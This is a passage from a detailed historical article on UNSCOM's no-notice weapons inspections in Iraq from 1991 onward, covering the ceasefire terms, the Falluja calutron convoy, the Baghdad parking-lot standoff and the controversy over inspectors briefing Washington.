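# UNSCOM's no-notice inspections in Iraq and the inspector espionage controversy

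## What the 1991 ceasefire required and what powers the inspectors had

The UN Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, just after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM also helped the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't use civilian nuclear technology for weapons, to dismantle Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. UNSCOM relied heavily on no-notice inspections, in which the Iraqi government learned the location only when the team set off or arrived. Iraq blocked many of these inspections and accused the inspectors of spying. In 1999, after the inspectors had left the country, newspapers quoting mostly unnamed officials reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

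Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Within days the UN Security Council passed Resolution 661, a trade embargo that cut off Iraq's oil exports, and early in 1991 a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out. The Council set the formal terms of peace in *Resolution 687* (1991), which it passed on 3 April by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Much of the resolution deals with borders, debts and compensation. Section C deals with weapons, and the preamble gives the reasons for it: Iraq had already used chemical weapons and had threatened to do so again, it had fired ballistic missiles in unprovoked attacks, and governments had reports that it had tried to acquire material for a nuclear weapon.

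### The bargain

Iraq had fifteen days to declare the location, amount and type of everything in the banned categories: chemical and biological weapons, ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, nuclear weapons and the material for them, and the plants and research behind all of these. It then had to hand its chemical and biological items to the new commission, destroy its missiles while the commission watched, and give its weapon-usable nuclear material to the IAEA. It also had to promise never to acquire any of this again and to accept "ongoing monitoring and verification" of the promise, with no end date.

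In return, paragraph 22 provided that the ban on buying Iraqi goods, which in practice meant oil, would lapse once the Council had approved a scheme for paying war compensation and agreed that Iraq had "completed all actions contemplated in paragraphs 8 to 13". The embargo on arms sales to Iraq would remain regardless.

The wording of that clause mattered later. Inspectors supplied the evidence, but the Council made the decision, and any of its five permanent members could block agreement indefinitely with a veto. The clause also had no intermediate stage, so on paper a country that had destroyed nine tenths of its weapons had earned the same relief as one that had destroyed none. A committee could approve exceptions to pay for food and other essential needs. Iraq also had to complete paragraph 10, its open-ended promise not to build weapons, and it wasn't obvious when that promise would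 count as fulfilled.

The Council does not seem to have expected disarmament to take long. It wanted a plan within 45 days and the disposal work done within 45 days of approving it. Seven years later the inspectors were still in Iraq and the embargo was still in place. The Council reviewed its sanctions every 60 days, and *Iraqi Violations of UN Resolutions since the Gulf War* (1997), a chronology by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, records that it renewed them every time. Iraq used inspectors' access to press for an end to sanctions. According to the same chronology, it threatened in October 1994, and again in 1995, to stop cooperating unless they ended. When Iraq did stop, in August 1998, it demanded an end to the oil embargo, according to a timeline that the White House (2002) published while building its case against Saddam Hussein. The White House had every reason to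 make Iraq look bad, but this account is consistent with the Council's terms, which tied lifting the embargo to disarmament.

The sequence also assumed that Iraq's declaration would be roughly honest, so that inspectors could go to the listed places, count what was there and destroy it. In a report to the Council in January 1999, UNSCOM wrote that it had instead been obliged to do "a degree of forensic work which was never intended", and that it had had to revise earlier favourable findings because they generally took Iraq's declarations at face value. The inspectors' powers were broad enough for investigative work, but the rules that would normally govern such work inside another country's ministries and barracks were mostly missing.

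### The access rights, in the order they came

Iraq's foreign minister accepted Resolution 687 in a letter of 6 April 1991. The UN Security Council's reply called the acceptance "irrevocable and without qualifying conditions", and on 11 April the Council declared the formal ceasefire in effect. The resolution provided for "immediate on-site inspection" of places Iraq declared and any others UNSCOM chose, but it did not settle how the inspections would work in practice.

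The answer came in an exchange of letters. On 6 May the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, sent Baghdad a list of privileges and immunities for the commission, and on 17 May the Iraqi foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, replied in a single sentence that his government concurred. The United Nations printed both letters in its legal yearbook for 1991. They come to less than four pages, and these are the rights that mattered most:

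- movement anywhere in Iraq "without advance notice";
- "unimpeded access to any site or facility", above or below ground, with any number of inspections running at once;
- copying records, removing and photographing items, and interviewing people;
- taking samples "of any kind" and sending them abroad for analysis;
- installing equipment for observation and monitoring;
- "unrestricted communication by radio, satellite or other forms of communication".

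Iraq did get some notice under these terms. The chairman of UNSCOM or the head of the IAEA had to tell it when an inspection was starting, name the site and the chief inspector, and estimate how many people were coming. Iraq would then immediately name a representative of its own. But the letters set no minimum interval between this message and the team's arrival, which, together with the right of free movement, made no-notice inspections lawful. Escorts were to accompany the team only at the chairman's request. The letters settled the inspectors' rights but contained little on procedure beyond these few terms, although *United Nations Special Commission*, UNSCOM's account of itself, describes them as the place where the UN and Iraq settled the "modalities", the arms-control term for detailed inspection procedures such as team size, escorts and waiting time.

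In June 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from a group of vehicles. On 15 August the UN Security Council unanimously passed *Resolution 707* (1991), which condemned Iraq's violations and demanded that it give inspectors "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to all areas, facilities, equipment, records and vehicles "which they wish to inspect". It also ordered Iraq to stop moving or destroying evidence, let UNSCOM fly its own planes and helicopters over the country, answer questions fully and promptly, and halt nearly all nuclear activity. Diplomats quoted the first phrase for the rest of the decade, but "which they wish to inspect" arguably changed more. Under the May letters Iraq could at least try to argue that an item had nothing to do with banned weapons, whereas Resolution 707 entitled inspectors to see anything they wished to inspect.

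The Council explicitly rejected that argument in September, while an inspection team sat in a Baghdad parking lot with documents that Iraq refused to let it take away. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, the Council's president stated on 24 September that the commission alone could decide which documents, sites and materials were subject to inspection.

In *Resolution 715* of 11 October 1991, the last of the founding texts, the UN Security Council approved separate long-term monitoring plans for UNSCOM and the IAEA. The plans shifted the focus from old weapons to ordinary industry. Iraq had to report regularly on any site or material, civilian or military, that it could use for banned purposes, and inspectors could visit at any time, with or without notice. UNSCOM later told the Council that it kept an inventory of dual-use items (things with permitted uses that could also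 help to make weapons) and tracked each one with tags, seals, remote sensors and aerial surveillance. Monitoring covered pesticide plants, vaccine laboratories and machine shops. Iraq also had to accept whatever personnel the commission designated, so it could not lawfully reject inspectors because of their nationality.

In the UN Security Council's debate on the plan, one speaker attacked it as "a new type of occupation" that would run every part of a country's life by remote control, and warned other states that they might be next. Iraq called the plans unlawful. The two sides spent ten days in New York in the late summer of 1993 working through the details, and the agenda in the 

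The IAEA's *Report on the High-Level Technical Talks* (1993) covered both monitoring procedures and the reports that the inspectors had to make to the Council under paragraph 22, the embargo clause. Iraq accepted Resolution 715 that November, two years after the Council passed it.

### Who did the work, and who paid

The commission itself was a board of 21 people, each from a different country, that met about twice a year. Its executive chairman ran the daily work. Rolf Ekeus, a Swedish diplomat, held the post from April 1991 until Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, took over on 1 July 1997. Butler left at the end of June 1999 and was not replaced. His American deputy, Charles Duelfer, looked after the office until December, when the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC.

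The Council assigned the nuclear work to the IAEA's director general personally, and he set up an Iraq Action Team outside the agency's regular inspection department. The team could inspect declared sites on its own authority, but UNSCOM had to designate any others. Ekeus explains this arrangement in his SIPRI essay *The United Nations Special Commission and the Iraq Action Team*. He writes that the Council thought the agency's governing structure unsuited to coercive searches and worried about the spread of weapon-design secrets. It also wanted its own subordinate body to be responsible for anything that touched Iraq's sovereignty, which the preamble of Resolution 687 had affirmed. Ekeus is describing his own organisation and calls the operation a remarkable success, but the division of labour he describes matches the text of the resolution.

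A small office in New York chose which undeclared buildings to enter. In a 1997 description of itself, UNSCOM put its total staff at about 120, not counting some 45 aircrew, spread between New York, a training and supply base in Bahrain and a monitoring centre in Baghdad. By April 1997, more than a thousand people from over 40 countries had served on inspection teams. Most were experts whose own governments lent and paid them. UNSCOM picked them for technical skill and tried to spread nationalities "within the range of available capabilities and experience". That condition greatly limited the mix, because few states had people who knew how to build a nerve-agent plant or a missile engine.

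UNSCOM received no money from regular UN dues. It relied on frozen Iraqi assets, voluntary contributions and, from December 1996, a share of Iraq's limited oil sales, and it spent roughly $25–30 million a year. Governments also provided aircraft, equipment and personnel, which UNSCOM valued at about twice its cash spending. By that estimate, about two thirds of its resources were loans and gifts in kind from states that had their own interest in Iraq. The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government, but the specialists lent by governments were not UN staff. The May letters gave them the legal status of "experts on mission", with matching immunities, and contained no rule about what they could report back home.

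### Managed access, and what Iraq did not get

Managed access is the arms controllers' term for rules, agreed in advance, that let inspectors answer a compliance question while the host protects unrelated secrets. The standard example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states began signing in January 1993, less than two years after the Iraq letters. It allows one member to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site in another, and the accused state cannot refuse. That state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team reaches the country. It may propose a different perimeter for the site and negotiate over it, but it must give some access inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of the team's arrival. During the inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers from desks, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed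 substances. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' doubts by other means.

Set beside the 1991 texts, the differences are these:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | Resolution 687 and the May 1991 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | No minimum |
| Area of search | Host may negotiate the perimeter, against a deadline | "Any site whatsoever", at UNSCOM's choice |
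| Shrouding | Host may cover or remove unrelated sensitive items | No provision |
| Samples | Host may limit analysis to listed chemicals | Any kind, with export for analysis |
| Duration | 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend | No limit |
| Choice of inspectors | Host may reject names on a standing list in advance | UNSCOM sends names; no right to reject |
| Unrelated confidential data | Host may ask the treaty's secretariat not to circulate it | No provision |

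The word "relevant" is the closest the letters come to limiting the inspectors' powers. Inspectors could examine, remove or photograph "any item relevant to the Special Commission's activities", but the word may apply only to items, which would leave the right to copy "any record, data or information" unlimited. This ambiguity made little difference in practice, because the Council had made UNSCOM the sole judge of what it could inspect.

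The terms were one-sided because Iraq had lost a war it started, whereas the Convention is a pact among states that presume one another innocent and may all host inspectors one day. Generous rules on shrouding would have helped Iraq hide its nerve gas, and negotiating a perimeter gives a host hours to remove evidence. This reasoning doesn't explain why the terms left out what happened to information after the inspectors had it. A rule against passing unrelated military secrets to other governments would not have slowed any search. The letters made the experts' papers inviolable under UN immunities and barred Iraq from restricting the team's radio and satellite links, but they put no limit on what the inspectors' observation equipment could record or who could see the recordings.

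Iraq signed these terms in May 1991, with its economy under embargo and foreign troops still on its soil. In June 1996, it got the first special procedures for sites it considered sensitive.

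## 1991: the first surprise searches and the Baghdad parking-lot standoff

The May 1991 letters allowed inspectors to turn up anywhere in Iraq without warning, but Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, at first told his teams to give Iraq at least 24 hours' notice of where they wanted to go, and 48 if possible. David Kay, an American political scientist on the agency's staff, broke this rule on 28 June, as he recounted in a Yale oral history, Kay and Sutterlin's *Interview with David Kay* (2000).

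The IAEA normally gave notice of its inspections, which checked that a country's nuclear material was where the country had declared it to be. Before the war, its inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, twice a year, and the facilities they inspected covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Leslie Thorne had served on the Action Team and led one of its 1991 missions. The arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had no surprise visits either, Kay recalled, and in one of them the two sides had haggled over which measuring stick inspectors could use on a vehicle leaving a plant. The negotiators assumed that a state would keep to a hard-won agreement or else cheat somewhere its rules did not cover.

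### The buried discs

The first team, of 34 people, went to Iraq in mid-May. Iraqi staff helped it find the declared uranium fuel, some of which they had moved out of Tuwaitha during the bombing and buried in farmland. But in the suspect buildings at Tuwaitha, the inspectors found no equipment and hardly any records. In one area, someone seemed to have wrecked buildings further after the bombing and scattered rubble from elsewhere over the ground. At another site, Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the team noted an electricity supply far too large for that purpose.

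According to Kay, American satellite photos had meanwhile shown Iraqi crews burying a lot of material beside Tuwaitha just before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors missed the burial, and photo analysts took it for a clean-up of bomb damage. As the inspectors were leaving the country, the crews dug the objects up and began to move them. One analyst recognised the odd shapes from pictures of another bombed site. The objects, which Thorne describes as discs, were magnets from calutrons, machines that enrich uranium for bombs.

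A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) explains that the heavier atoms follow a wider arc than the lighter ones, so pockets placed at the right points catch them separately. The United States used the method in the Second World War, then dropped it because it was inefficient. According to Kay, Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist behind the Iraqi programme, chose it partly because he knew that nobody would be looking for it. But the magnets were so large that Iraq had to carry them on tank transporters, which made them harder to hide.

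A second team of 18 arrived on 22 June under Maurizio Zifferero, the Italian head of the Action Team, to ask for the objects. Everyone at the IAEA agreed that the best approach was to show Iraqi officials the satellite photographs and demand to see what was in them. The American officials who supported the inspections refused because they regarded the images as among their country's most closely held secrets. Kay had heard that the first President Bush made the decision himself, though he said he had no direct knowledge of it. The team had to ask without the pictures, and the Iraqis predictably asked what it was talking about. Four days later, the American delegate told the Security Council that its members had seen some of the photographs.

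### Abu Ghraib: 80 hours

The team met Iraq's foreign minister at about eleven at night on 22 June and told the Iraqis where it wanted to go. The next morning its escorts drove it to a different place and insisted that it was the right one until the inspectors produced a satellite navigation receiver, still rare in 1991. Iraqi officials then refused the team entry to an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, on 23 and 25 June, according to a caption in the United Nations' photo archive *Field Coverage*. They argued, among other things, that the team had not asked for that camp a day ahead.

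Inspectors at the gate could hear vehicles moving the equipment. Kay, another American and a driver from New Zealand left the group and followed the fence in a Land Rover until they reached the noise, then climbed on the roof and photographed the loads over a bamboo screen. They talked their way into a neighbouring base and took more pictures from a rooftop until security men arrived. When Iraq opened the barracks at seven in the morning on 26 June, the equipment was gone.

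The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991) contains Iraq's defence at the Council's meeting that evening. Ambassador Abdul Amir al-Anbari pointed out that the team had insisted on coming during the Feast of the Sacrifice, a major Muslim holiday. The British delegate had remarked earlier in the meeting that the holiday did not seem to have slowed down the people removing the equipment. Al-Anbari also said that the war had destroyed Iraq's telephone system and that the officer in charge had no instructions to admit anyone. He said Iraq needed advance notice just to supply the transport and interpreters the inspectors had asked for. He argued that if Iraq had wanted to hide things, it would hardly have waited more than 80 days after the ceasefire resolution to do so.

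Some of the Iraqi complaint was reasonable, since a sentry in any army would be in trouble for letting foreigners into a barracks without orders. The holiday and the telephones could explain the closed gate, but not why crews were emptying the camp behind it. The notice rule had given the crews a head start and given officials a reason to turn the team away from any site it had not named the day before. Kay concluded that if he announced his destination, Iraq would either move the material or, if it couldn't, find a reason to refuse him.

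### "Toward"

On 26 June Blix recalled Zifferero and several others, leaving Kay in charge of five or six people with orders to keep pressing. They assumed their hotel rooms were bugged, so they talked while walking beside noisy roads. Some wanted to make an unannounced inspection at once, while others wanted to go home and report that Iraq was obstructing them.

By then American analysts thought they had found the magnets again, at a military camp a short way beyond the base the team had been trying to enter. When the Iraqis asked where the team would go the next day, Kay said it would be going "toward" the old base. He reasoned that prepositions are the hardest part of a foreign language, so the Iraqis would probably hear "to".

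On 28 June the convoy set off as usual, with Iraqi security cars in front and behind. At the last roadblock, Kay's driver cut in front of the escorts, who flashed their lights, sounded their horns and forced him to stop. Kay told them that he was going toward the base, just down the road, and agreed to follow. He was counting on them to keep driving, because they didn't know where he meant to stop. About 300 metres past the gate of the camp, the driver swung across the grass between the carriageways and drove back, arriving without escorts or other inspectors. Kay demanded entry in the name of the Security Council and threatened to call the Council on his satellite telephone, which he had set up because it still intimidated people.

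The camp's commander refused but offered to let the team put men on a water tower inside the fence. Ninety seconds into their videotape, dust clouds rise behind the camp as heavy vehicles drive away. The photo analysts had told Kay that the camp had no rear exit, but it had a small emergency one that did not show up on satellite pictures. Kay sent a few inspectors after the vehicles, and by Thorne's account they had to take a long detour through village markets to reach the motorway. Kay put the convoy at more than 85 vehicles and Thorne at nearly a hundred. It had left in such a hurry that much of the load was uncovered.

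The inspectors photographed it at close range. Iraqi soldiers fired into the air and tried to seize the cameras, according to a letter from Ekeus that the Los Angeles Times quoted the next day in *Iraqis Fire Shots to Bar U.N. Look at Suspect Site*. When the shooting began, Kay called Ekeus instead of Blix, his own superior, because Ekeus answered to the Security Council and Kay thought only the Council could protect his people.

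Kay is the main witness for the ruse, and his account centres on himself. His memory was also imperfect, since he put the original team at 11 people and the IAEA recorded 18. But Ekeus's letter, written at the time, confirms the loaded vehicles, the exit, the photographs and the shots, and Thorne wrote within months that the team had given no warning of where it was going.

Inspectors will find an object if the notice they give, plus any delay at the gate, is shorter than the time the host needs to move it. At Abu Ghraib, notice and delay totaled about 80 hours, which was long enough for Iraq to clear the barracks. Only the first night was notice, and Iraq refused entry for the other three days, so dropping the notice rule would not by itself have got the team in.

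The inspectors gave no notice at the second camp, which IAEA records call Falluja, but the magnets were already on vehicles and the Iraqis needed only minutes to start driving them away. They got the magnets out, but the surprise forced them to do it in daylight, with the magnets uncovered, in front of cameras. With a night's notice, the same convoy could have left before anyone was there to film it. Even without notice, the team needed the commander's offer of the tower, and six people could not have surrounded the camp even if they had known about the back exit. Kay had heard that the commander was shot the next day for his mistake, and believed it, but he gave no source.

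### What the photographs changed

The Security Council called the incident a "flagrant violation" and sent Blix, Ekeus and a senior UN disarmament official to Baghdad. Saddam Hussein announced that he had ordered full cooperation, while al-Anbari complained that some inspectors behaved like a colonial power. The delegation left on 4 July, reporting that Iraq's response still fell short. Three days later, Iraq declared a secret enrichment programme. According to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), it admitted exploring four methods and putting most of its effort into calutrons. Thorne adds that the declaration revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported. Iraqi forces had buried most of the equipment at scattered desert sites, and the next team dug up and counted what Iraq had listed. On 18 July the IAEA's board formally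 found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement.

Kay's method was less popular inside the agency than its results. Some of its ordinary inspectors told him he had endangered them, because other countries would now suspect them of planning surprise visits too. He thought he would have lost his job if he had come back with nothing. Still, colleagues came to accept that nothing else worked in Iraq. Blix's long-term monitoring plan, sent to the Council at the end of July, provided for unannounced inspections.

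### Two buildings in Baghdad

In September the inspectors used surprise searches to look for documents, which are much easier to hide than magnets. Iraq could drive an archive away in a few cars, copy it or burn it. Kay led the new team, which was much larger, with 44 people. Thorne writes that intelligence sources had directed it to two buildings in central Baghdad that Iraq had secretly used to design a nuclear weapon, and that a great many documents were still there because of a lapse in Iraqi security.

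On Monday 23 September the team arrived unannounced at a building next to the Al-Rashid Hotel, where Iraq was temporarily storing archives from its nuclear programme. The inspectors photographed the files until Iraqi officials threw them out and confiscated the papers. The officials promised to deliver everything to the team's hotel, and a large batch arrived during the night. Iraq had held the documents for some hours, long enough to sort them, and The Christian Science Monitor reported in *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership* that the inspectors found important items missing.

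On Tuesday the team went to a second building, a records office in an Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission compound. This time the inspectors resolved not to leave without the papers. Iraqi officials ordered them out and demanded all the film, videotape and documents from that day. Kay refused, talks broke down, and some 60 armed men surrounded the team's six cars and a bus in the parking lot.

### Four days in the parking lot

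By three the next morning the inspectors had been in their vehicles for more than 14 hours, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Deploys Missiles as Iraq Again Detains U.N. Inspectors*. They had water and American combat rations. They packed the papers into the cars and slept on top of the papers so that nobody could take them in the night. Kay gave live interviews to CNN by satellite telephone, and the siege became a television event, which probably gave the inspectors some protection.

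Iraq argued that the team had no right to the material. Al-Anbari called the papers personnel records that had nothing to do with the UN, and in a letter to the Council Iraq (1991) complained that inspectors had exceeded their mandate by photocopying the personal files of people who worked in industry and metallurgy. Ekeus did not deny that there were personnel files, but said his commission needed them to identify the key scientists and to learn how many people the programme employed and how it was organised. He was clearly right on the law, as the Council confirmed that day, but the May letters had no rule on what could happen to a list of named scientists once the UN had it.

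The Council's president, the French ambassador Jean-Bernard Mérimée, read out a demand that Iraq let the team go at once, with any documents the inspectors chose to take. The same day the United States announced that it was sending two battalions of Patriot anti-missile launchers to Saudi Arabia, to protect the area in case more American aircraft were sent there. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials were considering air strikes, and that some wanted to limit them to Iraq's remaining nuclear, chemical and biological sites and its command centres. The British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, said he saw no urgent need for force.

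The siege ended shortly before one in the morning on Saturday 28 September, about three and a half days after it began. The team stayed until dawn, because it did not want to move the documents in the dark. Kay and Iraqi officials had signed an agreement with three parts:

- the two sides would catalogue the paper documents together;
- the inspectors would copy the videotapes with Iraqi representatives present, and Iraq would get a set;
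- the team would develop the photographic film in Bahrain and tell Iraq what was on it.

The UN chronology attributes Iraq's change of mind to a statement in which the Security Council's president threatened enforcement. Newspapers that week gave the bargain more credit. Iraq had proposed the arrangements itself, and Ekeus called his concessions modest. *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Iraq relented under UN pressure but insisted on an inventory. Both accounts can be true, and it's hard to imagine Iraq accepting an inventory without the aircraft.

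The concession had a drawback, because Iraqi officials could tell from an exact list of the captured papers which denials would no longer work. Kay told Sutterlin that, when inspectors had evidence from foreign suppliers, the officials denied having an item if they thought the inspectors didn't know about it, and otherwise admitted to the quantity they thought the inspectors knew of.

Ekeus also said the Iraqis had been upset because they had never expected inspectors to go anywhere without telling them first. The remark was odd three months after Falluja, but it suggests that Baghdad still regarded notice as normal.

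### What the papers contained

The team brought out about 25,000 pages of paper, over 700 rolls of film and 19 hours of video. Thorne considered the most valuable item to be a progress report on the weapon's design. It described work on a polonium-beryllium initiator, which releases a burst of neutrons to start the chain reaction. The weapon was to use implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core of uranium or plutonium until it goes critical. Iraqi scientists had done theoretical calculations on a simple implosion system and begun work on the detonators and firing circuits. Payrolls and organisation charts showed that the programme was large and well funded.

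Robert Gallucci, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, who was in the parking lot with Kay, said that Iraq had worked on virtually every known method of enrichment, although it had no operating power station that needed enriched uranium. The purpose of the enrichment had been in question since Tarmiya, and the calutrons had more or less settled it in June. The September papers added direct evidence that people in Iraq had been designing a bomb.

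On 14 October, during the next inspection, Iraq acknowledged research into building a weapon. A week later it admitted that a complex at Al Atheer, officially a materials research centre, had also been used for weapons work. The IAEA told the Council that the admission confirmed the documents. Its inspectors believed that Iraq had done calculations and experiments on a basic weapon but did not yet have a workable design. The IAEA later reported that Iraq had cooperated least in June and September, when inspectors were discovering the most.

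### The calls to Washington

On Monday 30 September, the day the documents reached Bahrain, reporters in New York asked UN officials whether inspectors had passed the contents to the American government during the siege. Most officials only hinted that they had, and at one point suggested that it might not have happened. Ekeus said such briefings might have taken place and "may be understandable under the circumstances, but that is not the procedure". The Secretary-General's spokesman said any such briefings would have been improper, and Pérez de Cuéllar said he hoped nobody would confirm them.

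Late in the day, UNSCOM's spokesman admitted that inspectors had briefed the State Department by satellite telephone on some of the disputed documents during the first two days of the standoff, until UN officials in New York found out and ordered them to stop. The Los Angeles Times reported this in *U.N. Concedes Inspectors Relayed Iraqi Nuclear Data to Washington*. Its account rests on the UN's embarrassing admission about its own staff, while other reporting on the controversy often relies on unnamed officials.

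Armed men were demanding the papers back, and the Iraqis had already removed items from Monday's batch, so the inspectors had reason to save the important parts by reading them out over the phone. That was an argument for calling Ekeus in New York or Blix in Vienna, but it doesn't explain why they called one member state, especially the United States, which had just led a war against Iraq and was considering that same week whether to bomb its remaining nuclear sites. Washington would have seen much of the material eventually, because UNSCOM shared suppliers' names with governments that asked, and federal agencies were already hoping to use it to prosecute companies. The calls let Washington see the evidence before the UN had examined it or decided what to share.

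The calls also damaged the UN's reply to Iraq's accusations. On 24 September, the day the siege began, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz had said that Kay wanted the documents "for CIA purposes". American spokesmen called that nonsense, the Council rejected it, and President Bush shook his head in disgust when reporters asked whether anyone on the team was from the agency. Iraq went further and called the whole team an American front led by a CIA agent. Kay denied any connection with the CIA. The calls did not prove Iraq's charge against him, and none of the newspaper accounts contained other evidence for it. But the calls did show that the inspectors had been passing their findings to Washington on the day of Aziz's accusation and the denials.

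It didn't help that 27 of the team's 44 members were American. Kay said the IAEA had good technicians but hardly anyone who had ever worked on a nuclear weapon, so UNSCOM had to borrow specialists from governments and their weapons laboratories. "You need people who know nuclear weapons, not radio medical isotopes," he told Sutterlin. Blix disliked this arrangement because people his agency knew nothing about kept appearing on its missions. It's hard to see what else UNSCOM could have done, but only the United States could supply most of the expertise, and it was the government Iraq had most reason to fear.

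When Sutterlin brought up intelligence agents in 2000, Kay acknowledged that people had accused him and others of being agents. He said the question had to be "separated two ways". In one sense, he said, every team gathered intelligence because it was trying to find out what Iraq was trying to hide, which would have been unnecessary if Iraq's declarations had been honest. He never explained the other sense, and Sutterlin moved on to a different question.

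The parking-lot mission was Kay's last, because Blix told him afterwards that he could not go into Iraq again. Kay left the IAEA early in 1992, saying that he feared for the integrity of the inspections and could speak more freely outside. Ekeus planned to fly to Baghdad in the first week of October 1991 to settle with the Iraqi government how future inspections would be carried out, and his next team was about to start searching the countryside for missiles by helicopter.

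## 1992 to 1997: blocked entries, moved evidence and the search for Iraq's concealment system

On 5 July 1992 Iraqi officials refused to let an UNSCOM team into the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad, where the commission suspected Iraq kept papers on its banned weapons. The inspectors stayed outside and watched the building. Iraq organised hostile street demonstrations against them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery*. Major Karen Jansen, an American army officer who led one of the teams, told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the crowds sometimes numbered 1,500 to 3,000. She got on well with the usual escorts but worried about the armed state security men the authorities sent at tense moments.

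Iraq claimed that Jansen and the other team leader, Mark Silver, were CIA agents who had come to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. It had made a similar charge against Kay the year before. The UN could do little to rebut these charges because it refused to publish anything about its inspectors' careers, a policy it said protected them and their families. Kay, who had left the IAEA by then, thought this silence confirmed what ordinary people already believed. He admitted that earlier teams had included technicians on loan from intelligence agencies, but insisted that they had come for their skills and had not spied on Iraq.

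With the United States close to military action, Ekeus settled the dispute in late July. He left out inspectors from countries that had fought in the Gulf War, including the Americans, and Iraq let in a team of Germans, Swiss, Swedes and Finns. Several members of Congress attacked the deal. The 1991 terms gave Iraq no right to reject inspectors by nationality, but Ekeus had let it do so for one search. He insisted that Americans would take part in later missions.

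The new team found nothing. Jansen suspected that the Iraqis had removed papers, including some on the suppliers of Iraq's missile programme, while the inspectors waited. She may have been right, but the team would also have found nothing if the original tip had been wrong. At Falluja, by contrast, the inspectors had photographed the convoy.

The Security Council called the refusal a "material and unacceptable breach" of the ceasefire, stronger language than it had used before. It used the phrase again in January 1993, when Iraq barred the inspectors' plane from landing and the United States, Britain and France responded with missile strikes, and in June 1993, when Iraq obstructed the installation of monitoring cameras. The Washington Institute noted that the Council had not used the phrase again by October 1997, although Iraq had blocked many more searches.

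### Weapons that Iraq destroyed in secret

In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had destroyed many of its banned weapons itself the previous summer, although Resolution 687 required international supervision. UNSCOM took several years to reconstruct how this had happened, and its 1998 account appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008). In April 1991 Iraq split its missile force into one part to declare and one to keep. Iraq acknowledged in 1996 that it had formed a high-level committee under Tariq Aziz on 30 June 1991, two days after Kay's team photographed the magnets at Falluja. The committee decided to declare the nuclear programme, and UNSCOM believed that it also ordered the secret destruction. If so, the surprise search at Falluja helped push Iraq to destroy weapons, but in a way that left the inspectors unable to count them.

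UNSCOM's main tool was a material balance. The inspectors added up everything Iraq had bought or made, subtracted what Iraq had fired, tested or destroyed, and treated the remainder as possibly hidden. Each subtraction needed evidence, but Iraq said it had no records of the destruction because it had destroyed the items in secret, and asked UNSCOM to take its word.

For the long-range missiles Iraq had imported, UNSCOM eventually managed without those records. It gave its count to the Council in October 1997, in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997):

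| What happened to the imported missiles | Number |
|---|---|
| Training and other uses before 1980 | 8 |
| War with Iran, 1980–88 | 516 |
| Tests and experiments, 1985–90 | 69 |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 93 |
| Destruction under UNSCOM's supervision, July 1991 | 48 |
| Secret destruction by Iraq, July and October 1991 | 83 |
| Not accounted for | 2 |
| Total | 819 |

Missiles were easier to account for than bombs filled with biological agents, because UNSCOM knew how many missiles Iraq had imported and could identify an engine from a numbered part in the wreckage. Laboratories in France, Russia and the United States examined the remains and found engines from 83 of the 85 missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own. UNSCOM didn't know how many biological bombs Iraq had made, so it couldn't work out how many were missing.

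The missile engines Iraq had tried to build itself were harder to trace than the imported ones. Iraq said it had loaded the parts and tooling onto 11 trucks, each able to carry about 35 tons, and had destroyed nine of the loads at Al Alam, a dry riverbed near Tikrit. When an UNSCOM team dug there in September 1997, everything it found fitted into one 12-ton truck. The remains accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the major engine components Iraq had listed. After the team left, Iraq offered a new explanation, again without documents. It said its own crews had secretly dug up most of the scrap in April and May 1992 and melted it down so that the inspectors would not learn how far the engine work had got.

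The new story could have been true, since it gave Iraq a believable motive and explained the missing metal. But Iraq told it only after the digging had disproved the old one, and it had changed its account of its missile launchers in much the same way. It first said it had lost several in the war with Iran, then said it had destroyed them in the summer of 1991. In August 1997, after UNSCOM had shown this was false, it moved the date to October 1991. The total was the same in each version, but the last one meant that Iraq had kept launchers hidden for months after promising to give them up. When UNSCOM asked why, Aziz ordered his experts, in front of Butler, not to discuss it.

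### Hussein Kamel and the chicken farm

For a while UNSCOM had grown more confident despite these gaps. In June 1995 it was ready to consider moving the missile and chemical files from investigation to routine monitoring, which would have brought Iraq closer to selling oil again. It had also made an implicit deal with Aziz that he would reveal something about biological weapons if its June report was favourable enough. In July Iraq duly admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme, but claimed that it had never put the agents into weapons and had destroyed them before the Gulf War.

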